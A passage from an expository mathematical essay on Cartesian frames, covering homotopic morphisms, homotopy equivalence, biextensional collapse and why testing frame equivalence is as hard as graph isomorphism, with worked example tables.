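g₁(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f) = g₀(a)⋆f = a·h₀(f),

using the conditions on (g₁, h₁), (g₀, h₁) and (g₀, h₀) in turn. The two ends give the condition on (g₁, h₀), so the relation is symmetric.

It is also reflexive, because mixing a morphism with itself changes nothing. For transitivity, suppose that (g₀, h₀) is homotopic to (g₁, h₁), and (g₁, h₁) to (g₂, h₂). Then (g₀, h₁) and (g₁, h₂) are morphisms, and

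g₀(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f) = g₁(a)⋆f = a·h₂(f),

so (g₀, h₂) is a morphism. Being homotopic is therefore an equivalence relation on the morphisms from C to D.

Two morphisms that share a map are homotopic, because mixing them gives back one of the two. In particular, a morphism from a frame to itself is homotopic to the identity if either of its maps is the identity. This shortens many proofs. In the comments on *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), Garrabrant's fifth post in the series, a reader suggested that one proof had checked some backward maps where it should have checked the forward ones. The reply was that either check is enough, because the relation is symmetric.

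Homotopy also survives composition. Let (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) be homotopic morphisms from C to D, and let (j₀, k₀) and (j₁, k₁) be homotopic morphisms from D to a third frame P. The two composites are (j₀∘g₀, h₀∘k₀) and (j₁∘g₁, h₁∘k₁), and mixing them gives

(j₀∘g₀, h₁∘k₁) = (j₀, k₁) ∘ (g₀, h₁).

Both factors on the right are morphisms by assumption, so their composite is a morphism, and the two original composites are homotopic. We can therefore replace any morphism in a chain by a homotopic one, and the result will be homotopic to what we had before. (For the same reason, we still have a category if we treat homotopic morphisms as equal.)

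### What homotopic morphisms have in common

The following theorem explains what this definition means. Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D are homotopic exactly when, for every option a of C, the rows g₀(a) and g₁(a) of D have the same entries. In that case, for every environment f of D, the columns h₀(f) and h₁(f) of C also have the same entries.

Suppose first that the morphisms are homotopic. Then (g₀, h₁) is a morphism, so for every f

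g₀(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f) = g₁(a)⋆f,

and the two rows agree. Conversely, suppose that the rows agree for every a. Then

g₀(a)⋆f = g₁(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f),

so (g₀, h₁) is a morphism. The columns then agree as well, because (g₀, h₀) and (g₀, h₁) share a forward map, and the driver's example showed that this fixes the entries of the columns h selects. By transposition, we could equally start from agreement between the columns and deduce agreement between the rows.

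Two morphisms are therefore homotopic exactly when they define the same interface table, which has C's rows and D's columns. For the identity on M, the table is a copy of M, and for the swap, it is M with its rows exchanged. In the crossword comparison, each way of filling in the grid corresponds to one class of homotopic morphisms.

If D has no duplicate rows and C has no duplicate columns, then homotopic morphisms from C to D are equal. To see homotopic morphisms that differ, we have to add duplicates to the coin game. Suppose the agent can lay down heads with either hand, the environment can lay down tails with either hand, and the worlds still record only whether the coins match:

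| | heads | tails, left hand | tails, right hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **heads, left hand** | w₁ | w₀ | w₀ |
| **heads, right hand** | w₁ | w₀ | w₀ |
| **tails** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |

There are now 27 · 27 = 729 pairs of maps from the frame to itself. In any morphism, g must send the two heads rows to identical rows, because the heads rows agree in every column that h can select. It can't send all three rows to identical rows, because h would then have to select a column with the same world in every cell, and there is no such column. So g either keeps heads as heads and tails as tails or swaps them.

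If g fixes heads and tails, each heads row can go to either heads row, which gives 2 · 2 = 4 forward maps. There are likewise 4 backward maps, and all 16 combinations are morphisms. If g exchanges heads and tails, both heads rows go to the tails row, and the tails row can go to either heads row. This gives 2 forward maps and likewise 2 backward maps, so there are 4 morphisms. In total there are 20 morphisms in two homotopy classes, one for each morphism of the original game.

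The morphisms of a homotopy class always fill a complete rectangle in the grid of all forward maps against all backward maps, once we put the maps in a suitable order. Any forward map in the class forms a morphism with any backward map in it, by the definition and symmetry of homotopy. No map appears in two classes, because morphisms that share a map are homotopic. Here the rectangles are 4 × 4 and 2 × 2, and for the original game they are single cells.

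Four of the 20 morphisms are isomorphisms. They swap the two hands the agent can use to lay down heads, the two hands the environment can use to lay down tails, both pairs, or neither, and all four are homotopic to the identity. None of the morphisms that turn over both coins is an isomorphism any more, since each sends two heads rows to one tails row. But applying such a morphism twice takes heads back to heads, perhaps with the other hand, and tails back to tails, which is homotopic to the identity. So turning over the coins still has an inverse if we ignore which hand lays them down.

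The condition on rows is older than Cartesian frames. *Big Toy Models* (Abramsky, 2009) uses it to define a relation between morphisms of tables without duplicate columns, but does not call the relation homotopy. The paper's main example is a quantum system. The rows are the non-zero vectors that represent the system's states, the columns are yes-or-no questions, and each cell holds the probability of the answer "yes". Two rows are duplicates exactly when one vector is a complex multiple of the other, and physicists already regard such vectors as the same state. Multiplying every vector by −1 and leaving the questions alone does not change any of the probabilities, so it is a morphism from the system to itself that is homotopic to the identity but not equal to it.

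### The word "homotopy"

The term "homotopic" comes from topology. Two continuous functions p and q from a space X to a space Y are homotopic if we can continuously deform one into the other. More exactly, there must be a continuous function H that takes a point x of X and a time t between 0 and 1 to a point of Y, with H(x, 0) = p(x) and H(x, 1) = q(x). For example, on a disc centred at 0, H(x, t) = (1 − t)x shrinks the disc to its centre, so the identity is homotopic to the function that sends every point to 0. On a circle, the identity is not homotopic to any constant function.

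Garrabrant and colleagues explain the borrowed name by describing the mixed pair as a sort of "continuous deformation" from one morphism to the other. To get from (g₀, h₀) to (g₁, h₁), we first replace the backward map and then the forward map. The morphisms are homotopic if the mixed pair we have after the first replacement is also a morphism.

Homotopy still plays the same formal role in both settings. It is an equivalence relation on the maps between two fixed objects, and composition respects it. It also gives a weaker version of isomorphism, in which the composites of the two maps need only be homotopic to the identity rather than equal to it. For frames, this defines homotopy equivalence.

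Homotopy between frame morphisms has no equivalent of the path in topology. A topological deformation passes through a continuum of intermediate functions, and there can be several essentially different deformations between the same two functions. For example, a point on a circle can stay where it is, travel around once, or travel around twice, and none of these paths can be deformed into another while the start and finish stay fixed. Topologists learn a great deal about a space by classifying such paths. Two frame morphisms have only the mixed pair between them, which either is a morphism or is not, so there is nothing further to classify.

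The relation for frames is also much stricter than the one in topology. We can compare the two directly because a topological space can be written as a frame whose rows are its points and whose columns are its open sets, with a 1 in a cell if the point belongs to the set and a 0 if it doesn't. As Manzouri recounts, the morphisms between such frames are exactly the continuous functions, with h sending each open set to the set of points that g maps into it. By the theorem on rows, two continuous functions p and q are homotopic as morphisms of frames exactly when p(x) and q(x) belong to the same open sets for every x. They are then homotopic in topology too, since a sudden jump from p to q is continuous if no open set separates their values. The converse is false. Any two different points of a disc can be separated by an open set, so only equal functions from the disc to itself are homotopic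 as morphisms of frames, while in topology all continuous functions from the disc to itself are homotopic to each other.

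## A joint decision: maps in both directions without equivalence

Morphisms run both ways between the frame of a driver who has a forecast and the frame of a driver who has none, although the forecast changes what can happen to her. Garrabrant gives a smaller example of the same kind in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*. Two people shake hands only if both of them want to. One of them is the agent and the other is the environment, and each can offer a hand or refuse. The world is w₁ if they shake hands and w₀ if they don't:

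| K | refuse | offer |
|---|---|---|
| **refuse** | w₀ | w₀ |
| **offer** | w₀ | w₁ |

In the second frame, L, nobody has a choice and the hands never meet:

| L | only environment |
|---|---|
| **only option** | w₀ |

### A promise and a commitment

A morphism from K to L sends both rows of K to the only row of L. Its backward map sends L's column to a column of K, which must have w₀ in both rows because L contains no other world. "Refuse" is the only such column, so there is exactly one morphism from K to L.

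In the other direction, the backward map must send both columns of K to L's only column, and the forward map must send L's row to a row of K that contains only w₀. "Refuse" is again the only such row, so there is exactly one morphism from L to K.

Garrabrant reads the first morphism as a promise by the environment. If the other person promises to refuse, we can delete the "offer" column, and the agent's choice no longer matters. The second morphism is a commitment by the agent. If the agent commits to refusing, we can delete the "offer" row, and the other person's choice no longer matters. Either way the world will be w₀, as in L.

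Garrabrant and colleagues turn these two ideas into operations on frames. Assuming keeps only some of the columns, and committing keeps only some of the rows. A frame always has a morphism to the frame left after an assumption, since the backward map can send each remaining column to itself. The frame left after a commitment always has a morphism to the original, since the forward map can send each remaining row to itself. So an assumption never makes an agent weaker, and a commitment never makes it stronger. Apart from a duplicate row or column, either operation turns K into L, so each frame's agent is at least as strong as the other's.

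### Coming back to a copy

Two frames C and D are homotopy equivalent, written C ≃ D, if some morphism φ from C to D and some morphism ψ from D to C undo each other up to homotopy. This means that both composites, ψ∘φ from C to itself and φ∘ψ from D to itself, are homotopic to identity morphisms.

Let φ = (g, h) and ψ = (j, k). A round trip from a row a of C through D ends at the row j(g(a)). By the theorem on homotopic morphisms, ψ∘φ is homotopic to the identity exactly when, for every a, this row has the same entries as a, though it need not be a itself. The same must hold for round trips that start in D.

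For K and L there is only one pair of morphisms to try. The trip from L to K and back is the identity, because L has only one row and one column. On the trip from K to L and back, the forward maps take both rows of K to L's only row and then to "refuse". The backward maps likewise take both columns to "refuse". This composite is a morphism, but for it to be homotopic to the identity, the two rows of K would have to agree:

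| environment | offer·e | refuse·e |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | w₀ | w₀ |
| offer | w₁ | w₀ |

They differ in the second line, where the handshake is missing. So K and L are not homotopy equivalent, even though one of the two composites is homotopic to the identity. This is why the definition needs a condition on both composites.

The loss of w₁ is an instance of a general fact: homotopy equivalent frames have the same image. To prove it, take any cell of C. Then

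a·e = j(g(a))·e = g(a)⋆k(e).

The first equality holds because the round trip sends a to a copy of itself, and the second is the morphism condition on (j, k). The right-hand side is a cell of D, so every world that occurs in C also occurs in D. Swapping C and D gives the converse. Since w₁ occurs in K but not in L, we could have ruled out an equivalence without looking at any morphisms.

### A pair that passes

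Suppose instead that the other person will take the agent's hand, or leave it alone, whether or not the agent offers it. Call this frame N:

| N | leave | take |
|---|---|---|
| **refuse** | w₀ | w₁ |
| **offer** | w₀ | w₁ |

Compare it with a frame Q in which the agent has only one option:

| Q | leave | take |
|---|---|---|
| **stand there** | w₀ | w₁ |

From N to Q, let the forward map send both rows to "stand there", and let the backward map send each column to the column of the same name. From Q to N, let the forward map send "stand there" to "refuse", and let the backward map again preserve names. Both pairs are morphisms, because every row of either frame has w₀ under "leave" and w₁ under "take".

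The composite from Q to N and back to Q is the identity. The composite from N to Q and back to N sends both rows of N to "refuse" and fixes every column. It differs from the identity only in its forward map, so the two are homotopic. Hence N ≃ Q. The same argument works if we send "stand there" to "offer" instead.

The round trips from K and from N both send the row for offering a hand to the row for refusing. In N this makes no difference to the world, whatever the other person does, but in K it prevents a handshake whenever the other person offers a hand.

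### Why it is an equivalence relation

Every frame is homotopy equivalent to itself, with the identity as both morphisms. The relation is symmetric because the definition treats φ and ψ alike. For transitivity, suppose that φ₀: C → D and ψ₀: D → C make C and D homotopy equivalent, and that φ₁: D → P and ψ₁: P → D do the same for D and a third frame P. If we go from C to P and back, the composite is

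(ψ₀∘ψ₁) ∘ (φ₁∘φ₀) = ψ₀ ∘ (ψ₁∘φ₁) ∘ φ₀.

The middle part is homotopic to the identity on D. Composition respects homotopy, so we can replace that part with the identity. The whole chain is therefore homotopic to ψ₀∘φ₀, which is homotopic to the identity on C. Starting from P, we get φ₁ ∘ (φ₀∘ψ₀) ∘ ψ₁, which reduces in the same way to φ₁∘ψ₁ and then to the identity on P. So C ≃ P.

Isomorphic frames are homotopy equivalent, because an isomorphism and its inverse compose to the identity in both orders and the identity is homotopic to itself. Homotopy equivalence is strictly weaker than isomorphism, since N and Q are homotopy equivalent but not isomorphic: N and Q have different numbers of rows, two and one, so no bijection matches them. It is strictly stronger than the existence of morphisms in both directions, since K and L have such morphisms but are not homotopy equivalent.

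### Two senses of "stronger"

Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, justifies the strength reading with the theorem that if there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. The agents of homotopy equivalent frames can therefore ensure the same sets. But this argument uses only the existence of morphisms in both directions, so it also applies to K and L. Both agents can ensure {w₀} and {w₀, w₁} and nothing else, so they are equally strong if strength means what an agent can ensure.

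An agent who would like to shake hands still has a reason to prefer K. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant concedes that "at least as strong" combines two ideas that usually go together but do not in this case. L's agent is stronger because the environment can do less to interfere, while K's agent is stronger because it has more options.

The interface table of a morphism from C to D separates the two ideas. It has the rows of C and the columns of D, and the morphism goes from C to this table and then to D. Each column of the table is a copy of a column of C, so the first step only deletes and copies columns. Each row of the table is a copy of a row of D, so the second step only merges identical rows and adds rows. Apart from copying and merging, then, D's agent can be stronger than C's only by facing fewer columns, having more rows to choose from, or both.

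The first half of the morphism from K to L deletes the "offer" column, and the second half merges two rows that have become identical. The first half of the morphism from L to K copies L's column, and the second half adds the "offer" row. Each morphism improves the agent's position in only one sense, and a comparison that accepts either sense rates each agent at least as highly as the other.

In the example of the driver's forecast, a single morphism mixes the two senses. Without the forecast, the seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway is always worth 5. The morphism to the frame with the forecast drops the rain column, while the morphism back sends both roads to the highway and every kind of weather to cloud. The interface table of the morphism back has a 5 in each of its six cells. To reach this table from the frame with the forecast, we delete the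 sun column and make three copies of the cloud column. To get from the table to the frame without the forecast, we merge the two identical rows into the highway and add the seaside road with its full range of weather. So the driver without a forecast counts as at least as strong as the driver with one, but only because the comparison first removes sun from the weather the better-informed driver can face, treating it as an obstacle even though she would hope for it.

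Composing the two morphisms in either order sends the seaside road to the highway, and the two roads are not copies of each other in either frame. No other choice of morphisms would give a homotopy equivalence, because homotopy equivalent frames have the same image and world 1 occurs only in the frame without the forecast.

### How much mutual maps can miss

In both the handshake and the forecast, one world fills a whole row and a whole column. In K that world is w₀, which either side can force by refusing. In both of the driver's frames it is 5, which fills the highway row and the cloud column. Whenever a world w fills a whole row and a whole column of a frame, there are morphisms in both directions between that frame and the one-cell frame containing w, for the same reason as with K and L. Composing these morphisms gives morphisms in both directions between any two such frames with the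 same w.

The other cells don't matter, so in a table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, we could fill one row and one column with w₀ and the remaining 998,001 cells with anything. If morphisms in both directions were enough to make two frames the same, this table would be the same as having no choice at all. Its agent can indeed ensure only the sets that contain w₀, since the environment can always select the column of w₀s.

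K and L differ in what their agents can observe, though not in what they can ensure. In Garrabrant's definition, an agent observes a set S of worlds if it can follow any policy that depends on whether the world is in S. More exactly, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, the agent must have a row a that agrees with a₀ in every column where a's world is in S, and with a₁ in every other column. L's agent has only one row, so it trivially observes every set.

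K's agent does not observe {w₁}, because neither row works when a₀ is "refuse" and a₁ is "offer". In the column where the other person offers a hand, the "refuse" row gives w₀, which is outside the set, so it would have to agree with "offer", which gives w₁. The "offer" row gives w₁, which is in the set, so it would have to agree with "refuse", which gives w₀. Garrabrant proves that homotopy equivalent agents observe the same sets, and this proof does use the condition on the composites.

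Two frames can also have the same image, the same ensurable sets and morphisms in both directions without being homotopy equivalent. In another of Garrabrant's examples, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob:

| | Bob picks cake | Bob picks pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **ask Bob** | cake | pie |

In a smaller frame, Alice has to decide for herself, so there are two rows, "cake" and "pie", and a single column. The same worlds occur in both frames, and in both Alice can guarantee cake and can guarantee pie. From the smaller frame to the larger, we send each row to the row of the same name and both of Bob's columns to the single column. In the other direction, we can send the single column to either of Bob's columns. If we send it to "Bob picks cake", then "ask Bob" has to go to "cake", and if we send it to "Bob picks pie",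 then "ask Bob" has to go to "pie".

Any morphism from the smaller frame must send "cake" to "cake" and "pie" to "pie", because no other rows of the larger frame contain only one dessert. A round trip from the larger frame therefore turns "ask Bob" into "cake" or "pie", and neither is a copy of it, so the frames are not homotopy equivalent. Leaving the decision to Bob doesn't let Alice guarantee anything new, but it lets her make the dessert depend on his choice.

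## Two three-by-three tables: removing duplicate rows and columns

To show that Alice's two frames are not homotopy equivalent, we had to consider every round trip between them. A quicker test is to delete repeated rows and columns and compare what remains. In *Biextensional Equivalence*, the third post in his series, Garrabrant illustrates it with two frames over the worlds w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃. Call them T₁ and T₂:

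| T₁ | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| **a₃** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |

| T₂ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |
| **b₂** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
| **b₃** | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |

The same four worlds appear in both tables, but w₁ fills four cells of T₁ and only one cell of T₂, so the frames are not isomorphic.

### Collapsing the tables

In T₁, the rows a₁ and a₃ have the same entries. Deleting a₃ leaves:

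| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |

The columns e₂ and e₃ also have the same entries. Deleting e₃ leaves a table with no repetition:

| | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ |

In T₂, b₃ repeats b₁ and f₃ repeats f₁. Deleting b₃ gives the rows (w₂, w₃, w₂) and (w₀, w₁, w₀), and deleting f₃ then gives:

| | f₁ | f₂ |
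|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | w₂ | w₃ |
| **b₂** | w₀ | w₁ |

The two small tables differ only in the order of their rows and in their labels, so they are isomorphic.

In general, two options a₀ and a₁ of a frame C = (A, E, ·) are duplicates, written a₀ ~ a₁, if a₀·e = a₁·e for every e in E. Two environments e₀ and e₁ are duplicates, written e₀ ~ e₁, if a·e₀ = a·e₁ for every a in A. A frame is biextensional if no two different options are duplicates and no two different environments are duplicates. (Logicians call a function extensional if only its values matter. Here this holds on both sides of the table.)

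Being duplicates is an equivalence relation, so it sorts the options into classes. Let â be the class that contains a, and let Â be the set of all these classes. Define ê and Ê in the same way for environments. The biextensional collapse of C is the frame Ĉ = (Â, Ê, ·) with

â·ê = a·e.

For T₁, the classes of options are {a₁, a₃} and {a₂}, and the classes of environments are {e₁} and {e₂, e₃}, so the collapse is a two-by-two table. Merging a class into one row has the same effect as deleting all but one of its members.

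### Why the order of deletion doesn't matter

The definition of the collapse fills each cell by picking one option and one environment from the classes concerned, so we have to check that another pick would give the same world. Suppose a₀ ~ a₁ and e₀ ~ e₁. Then

a₀·e₀ = a₁·e₀ = a₁·e₁.

The first equality holds because the two rows agree in column e₀, and the second because the two columns agree in row a₁. So the collapse is well defined.

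The collapse has no duplicate rows or columns. If â₀ and â₁ are different classes, then a₀ and a₁ are not duplicates, so there is an environment e with a₀·e ≠ a₁·e. The rows â₀ and â₁ therefore differ in column ê. The same argument on the transposed table shows that no two columns are duplicates.

This needed a proof because deleting a column can create new duplicates among the rows. In the handshake frame K, for example, deleting the "offer" column, which is not a duplicate of "refuse", makes the two rows identical. Deleting a column that has a duplicate can't do this, because any difference between two rows in the deleted column also appears in the copy we keep.

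For the same reason, we can delete duplicates in any order. As long as we keep at least one column from each class, two rows agree in the remaining columns exactly when they agree in all the original columns. Deleting duplicate columns therefore never changes which rows are duplicates, and the same holds with rows and columns swapped. In a finite table, every order ends with one row from each class of rows and one column from each class of columns.

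Deleting duplicates in a different order can leave different members of a class. If we delete a₁ from T₁ instead of a₃, the remaining rows are a₂ and a₃, and the final table has (w₂, w₃) above (w₀, w₁). But the map that sends each remaining row and column to its class is always an isomorphism between the final table and the collapse, so all possible final tables are isomorphic.

A frame C is biextensional exactly when C ≅ Ĉ. If C has no duplicate rows or columns, each class has one member, so replacing each member by its class only relabels the frame. Conversely, Ĉ has no duplicates, and isomorphisms preserve this property, so if C ≅ Ĉ, then C has no duplicates either.

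### The equivalence theorem

The central theorem is that two frames C and D are homotopy equivalent (C ≃ D) exactly when their collapses are the same up to labels and order (Ĉ ≅ D̂).

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be biextensional frames. We show that they are homotopy equivalent exactly when they are isomorphic. Isomorphic frames are always homotopy equivalent, so we only need to prove the converse. Let (g, h) from C to D and (j, k) from D to C be morphisms that make the frames homotopy equivalent. Mapping C to D and back then takes each row of C to a row with the same entries, so j(g(a)) ~ a for every a in A. Since C has no duplicate rows, j(g(a)) = a. In the same way, g(j(b)) = b for every b in B, so g is a bijection.

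Homotopic morphisms also agree on columns, so h(k(e)) ~ e for every e in E and k(h(f)) ~ f for every f in F. Neither frame has duplicate columns, so h(k(e)) = e and k(h(f)) = f. This makes h a bijection too, so (g, h) is an isomorphism.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that h is one-to-one without using the second fact about columns. If h(f₁) = h(f₂), then for every a

g(a)⋆f₁ = a·h(f₁) = a·h(f₂) = g(a)⋆f₂.

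Since g reaches every row of D, the columns f₁ and f₂ agree everywhere and must be the same column.

Next, we show that every frame is homotopy equivalent to its collapse. We need a morphism in each direction between C and Ĉ. From C to Ĉ, let the forward map send each option a to its class â, and let the backward map s send each class of environments to one of its members. (In an infinite frame, choosing the members may require the axiom of choice.) For any option a and any class y of environments, the morphism condition is

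a·s(y) = â·y,

which holds by the definition of the collapse, because s(y) is a member of y.

To define a morphism from Ĉ to C, let the forward map r send each class of options to one of its members, and let the backward map send each environment e to its class ê. The condition x·ê = r(x)·e holds for every class x of options and every e, for the same reason.

Going from Ĉ to C and back sends each class to one of its members and then to that member's class, so this composite is the identity. Going from C to Ĉ and back sends an option a to its class and then to the chosen member r(â), which is a duplicate of a but may not be a itself. By the theorem on homotopic morphisms, this second composite is homotopic to the identity, so C ≃ Ĉ.

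The central theorem now follows by chaining equivalences. If C ≃ D, then

Ĉ ≃ C ≃ D ≃ D̂,

so Ĉ and D̂ are homotopy equivalent. Since both are biextensional, they are isomorphic. Conversely, if Ĉ ≅ D̂, then C ≃ Ĉ ≃ D̂ ≃ D.

We call two frames biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are isomorphic. By the theorem, this is the same as homotopy equivalence, so we write ≃ for both. Garrabrant's post starts from homotopy equivalence and uses the collapse to explain it, while Garrabrant and colleagues take isomorphic collapses as their definition and discuss homotopy only in an appendix.

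Each class of equivalent frames contains exactly one biextensional frame up to isomorphism. It contains at least one because the collapse of any member is biextensional and belongs to the class. Any two are isomorphic because equivalent biextensional frames are always isomorphic. In a class of finite frames, the biextensional frame has the fewest rows and columns, since every other member has at least one row for each of its rows and at least one column for each of its columns.

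The theorem settles several earlier examples. The handshake frames K and L have no duplicates and differ in size, so they are not equivalent. Alice's two frames are not equivalent for the same reason. Merging the two rows of N gives Q up to labels, and the coin game with a choice of hands collapses to M.

### Copying and deleting

A reply in the comments on Garrabrant's post describes equivalence in terms of moves on a table. Each move either copies a row or column or deletes one that has a duplicate. Two finite frames are equivalent exactly when we can turn one into the other by such moves, ignoring the labels and order of the rows and columns.

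This follows from the theorem. A move can change only the labels of the collapse, so frames connected by moves are equivalent. Conversely, if two frames are equivalent, we can delete duplicates from the first until only its collapse is left, reorder the rows and columns to match the collapse of the second, and then add the second frame's duplicates.

For T₁ and T₂ this takes four moves. Delete a₃ and e₃ from T₁, and then copy the row a₂ and the column e₁:

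| | e₁ | e₂ | copy of e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |
| **copy of a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |

If we exchange the first two rows, we get T₂.

Three moves would not be enough, because each move changes the number of copies of only one row or column, and here four of these numbers have to change:

| | copies in T₁ | copies in T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| row containing w₀ and w₁ | 2 | 1 |
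| row containing w₂ and w₃ | 1 | 2 |
| column containing w₀ and w₂ | 1 | 2 |
| column containing w₁ and w₃ | 2 | 1 |

These numbers also determine how often each world occurs. The world w₁ lies where the first listed row crosses the last listed column, so it fills 2 · 2 = 4 cells of T₁ and 1 · 1 = 1 cell of T₂. A finite frame is determined, up to isomorphism, by its collapse and the number of copies of each row and column, so collapsing discards only the numbers of copies.

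### The same pair by explicit morphisms

We can also show that T₁ ≃ T₂ directly from the definition of homotopy equivalence. This requires a morphism (g, h) from T₁ to T₂, and there are 27 · 27 = 729 candidate pairs of maps.

As in the driver's example, g can only send a row to one that contains no new worlds, so it must send a₁ and a₃ to b₂ and can send a₂ to b₁ or b₃. By the same argument on columns, h must send f₁ and f₃ to e₁ and can send f₂ to e₂ or e₃. We take g(a₂) = b₁ and h(f₂) = e₂.

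The nine equations of the morphism condition hold, because both frames give the same interface table:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |
| **a₂** | w₂ | w₃ | w₂ |
| **a₃** | w₀ | w₁ | w₀ |

For the return morphism (j, k) from T₂ to T₁, let j send b₁ and b₃ to a₂ and send b₂ to a₁. Let k send e₁ to f₁, and send e₂ and e₃ to f₂. Its nine equations also hold, with this interface table:

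| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |
| **b₂** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| **b₃** | w₂ | w₃ | w₃ |

We still have to check both round trips. The trip from T₁ to T₂ and back returns a₁ to itself through b₂ and a₂ to itself through b₁, but takes a₃ through b₂ to a₁. Comparing each row with the row where it ends gives another nine equations, which hold because a₁ is a copy of a₃. The trip from T₂ to T₁ and back fixes b₁ and b₂ and takes b₃ to b₁. It gives the last nine equations, which hold because b₁ is a copy of b₃.

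We checked 36 equations after finding two suitable pairs of maps. Counting the other choices for g and h, there are four morphisms from T₁ to T₂ and four from T₂ to T₁. All four in each direction are homotopic, so any of the 16 combinations would have worked. Much of the effort therefore goes into choosing between duplicate rows and columns, which the collapse removes at the start.

The table method is even more useful when two frames are not equivalent. Suppose we exchange w₁ and w₃ throughout T₂. The new frame has the same image as before, and it collapses to:

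| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **b₁** | w₂ | w₁ |
| **b₂** | w₀ | w₃ |

Here w₀ shares a row with w₃, but in the collapse of T₁ it shares a row with w₁. No reordering can change which worlds share a row, so this frame is not equivalent to T₁. To reach the same conclusion from the definition, we would have to show that no pair of morphisms works.

Garrabrant keeps both definitions because the one with morphisms is easier to use in category theory. That definition suits general proofs about frames whose entries we don't know.

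### Finding duplicates is fast

To find the duplicate rows of a table with m rows and n columns, we can compare every pair of rows. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for a thousand rows, and each comparison involves at most n cells. A quicker method is to number the worlds and sort the rows in dictionary order, which puts identical rows next to each other. Sorting a thousand rows takes roughly 10,000 comparisons between rows. We then do the same for the columns.

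After collapsing two frames, we still have to decide whether the results are isomorphic, which is often easy. If the collapsed frames differ in their number of rows or columns, or in how often some world occurs, they are not isomorphic. If every world occurs only once, as in the collapse of T₁, the position of each world in the second table determines how to match the rows and columns.

When a few worlds occur many times, there may be no such clue. We could try every order of one table's rows, sorting its columns each time and checking whether they match the other table's columns. With 10 rows there are 3,628,800 orders, and with 20 rows there are about 2.4 · 10¹⁸.

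### Graphs as tables

A graph consists of vertices and edges, where each edge joins two different vertices and no two edges join the same pair. Two graphs are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their vertices also matches their edges. The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two given finite graphs are isomorphic.

We can write a graph as a frame over the worlds 0 and 1, with a row for each vertex and a column for each edge. A cell contains 1 if the vertex is an end of the edge and 0 otherwise. *Testing isomorphism between tuples of subspaces* (King, Mixon and Waldron, 2021) points out that matching two such tables by reordering rows and columns is the graph isomorphism problem.

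To prove this, let G and H be graphs, and let (g, h) be an isomorphism from the table of G to the table of H. The map g takes vertices of G to vertices of H, and h takes edges of H to edges of G. The morphism condition is that for every vertex v of G and every edge e of H,

v is an end of h(e) exactly when g(v) is an end of e.

So if h(e) joins u and v, then e joins g(u) and g(v). Since h is a bijection between the edges, g matches the edges of G with those of H, and the graphs are isomorphic. Conversely, given a matching g of the vertices that also matches the edges, let h send each edge of H to the edge of G that g matches with it. Then (g, h) is an isomorphism of tables.

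However, we want to test for equivalence, which ignores duplicates. A triangle with one isolated vertex (a vertex with no edges) is not isomorphic to a triangle with two, but their tables have the same collapse because each isolated vertex gives a row of 0s. We therefore need to know when a graph's table has duplicates.

No two columns are duplicates, because no two edges have the same pair of ends. Suppose that two vertices u and v have identical rows. If the rows contain only 0s, both vertices are isolated. Otherwise, u is an end of some edge. Since the rows are identical, every edge at u or v joins the two vertices. Only one edge can join them, so u and v have no other edges, and the edge between them is isolated.

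A graph with no isolated vertices and no isolated edges therefore has a biextensional table. Two such graphs have equivalent tables exactly when the tables are isomorphic, which happens exactly when the graphs are isomorphic. Excluding isolated vertices and edges doesn't make testing graph isomorphism easier, since we can count them in each graph, compare the counts and delete them. So a fast test for frame equivalence would give a fast test for graph isomorphism. In the terminology of King and colleagues, testing frame equivalence is GI-hard.

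The following tables come from a hexagon and from a pair of triangles. Each column heading gives the two ends of an edge.

| Hexagon | 12 | 23 | 34 | 45 | 56 | 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

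| Two triangles | 12 | 23 | 31 | 45 | 56 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two tables are not equivalent. Neither has duplicate rows or columns, and counting entries can't distinguish them because every row and column of both contains exactly two 1s. But in the second table, all the 1s in rows 1, 2 and 3 lie in three columns, while in the first, the 1s in any three rows occupy at least four columns.

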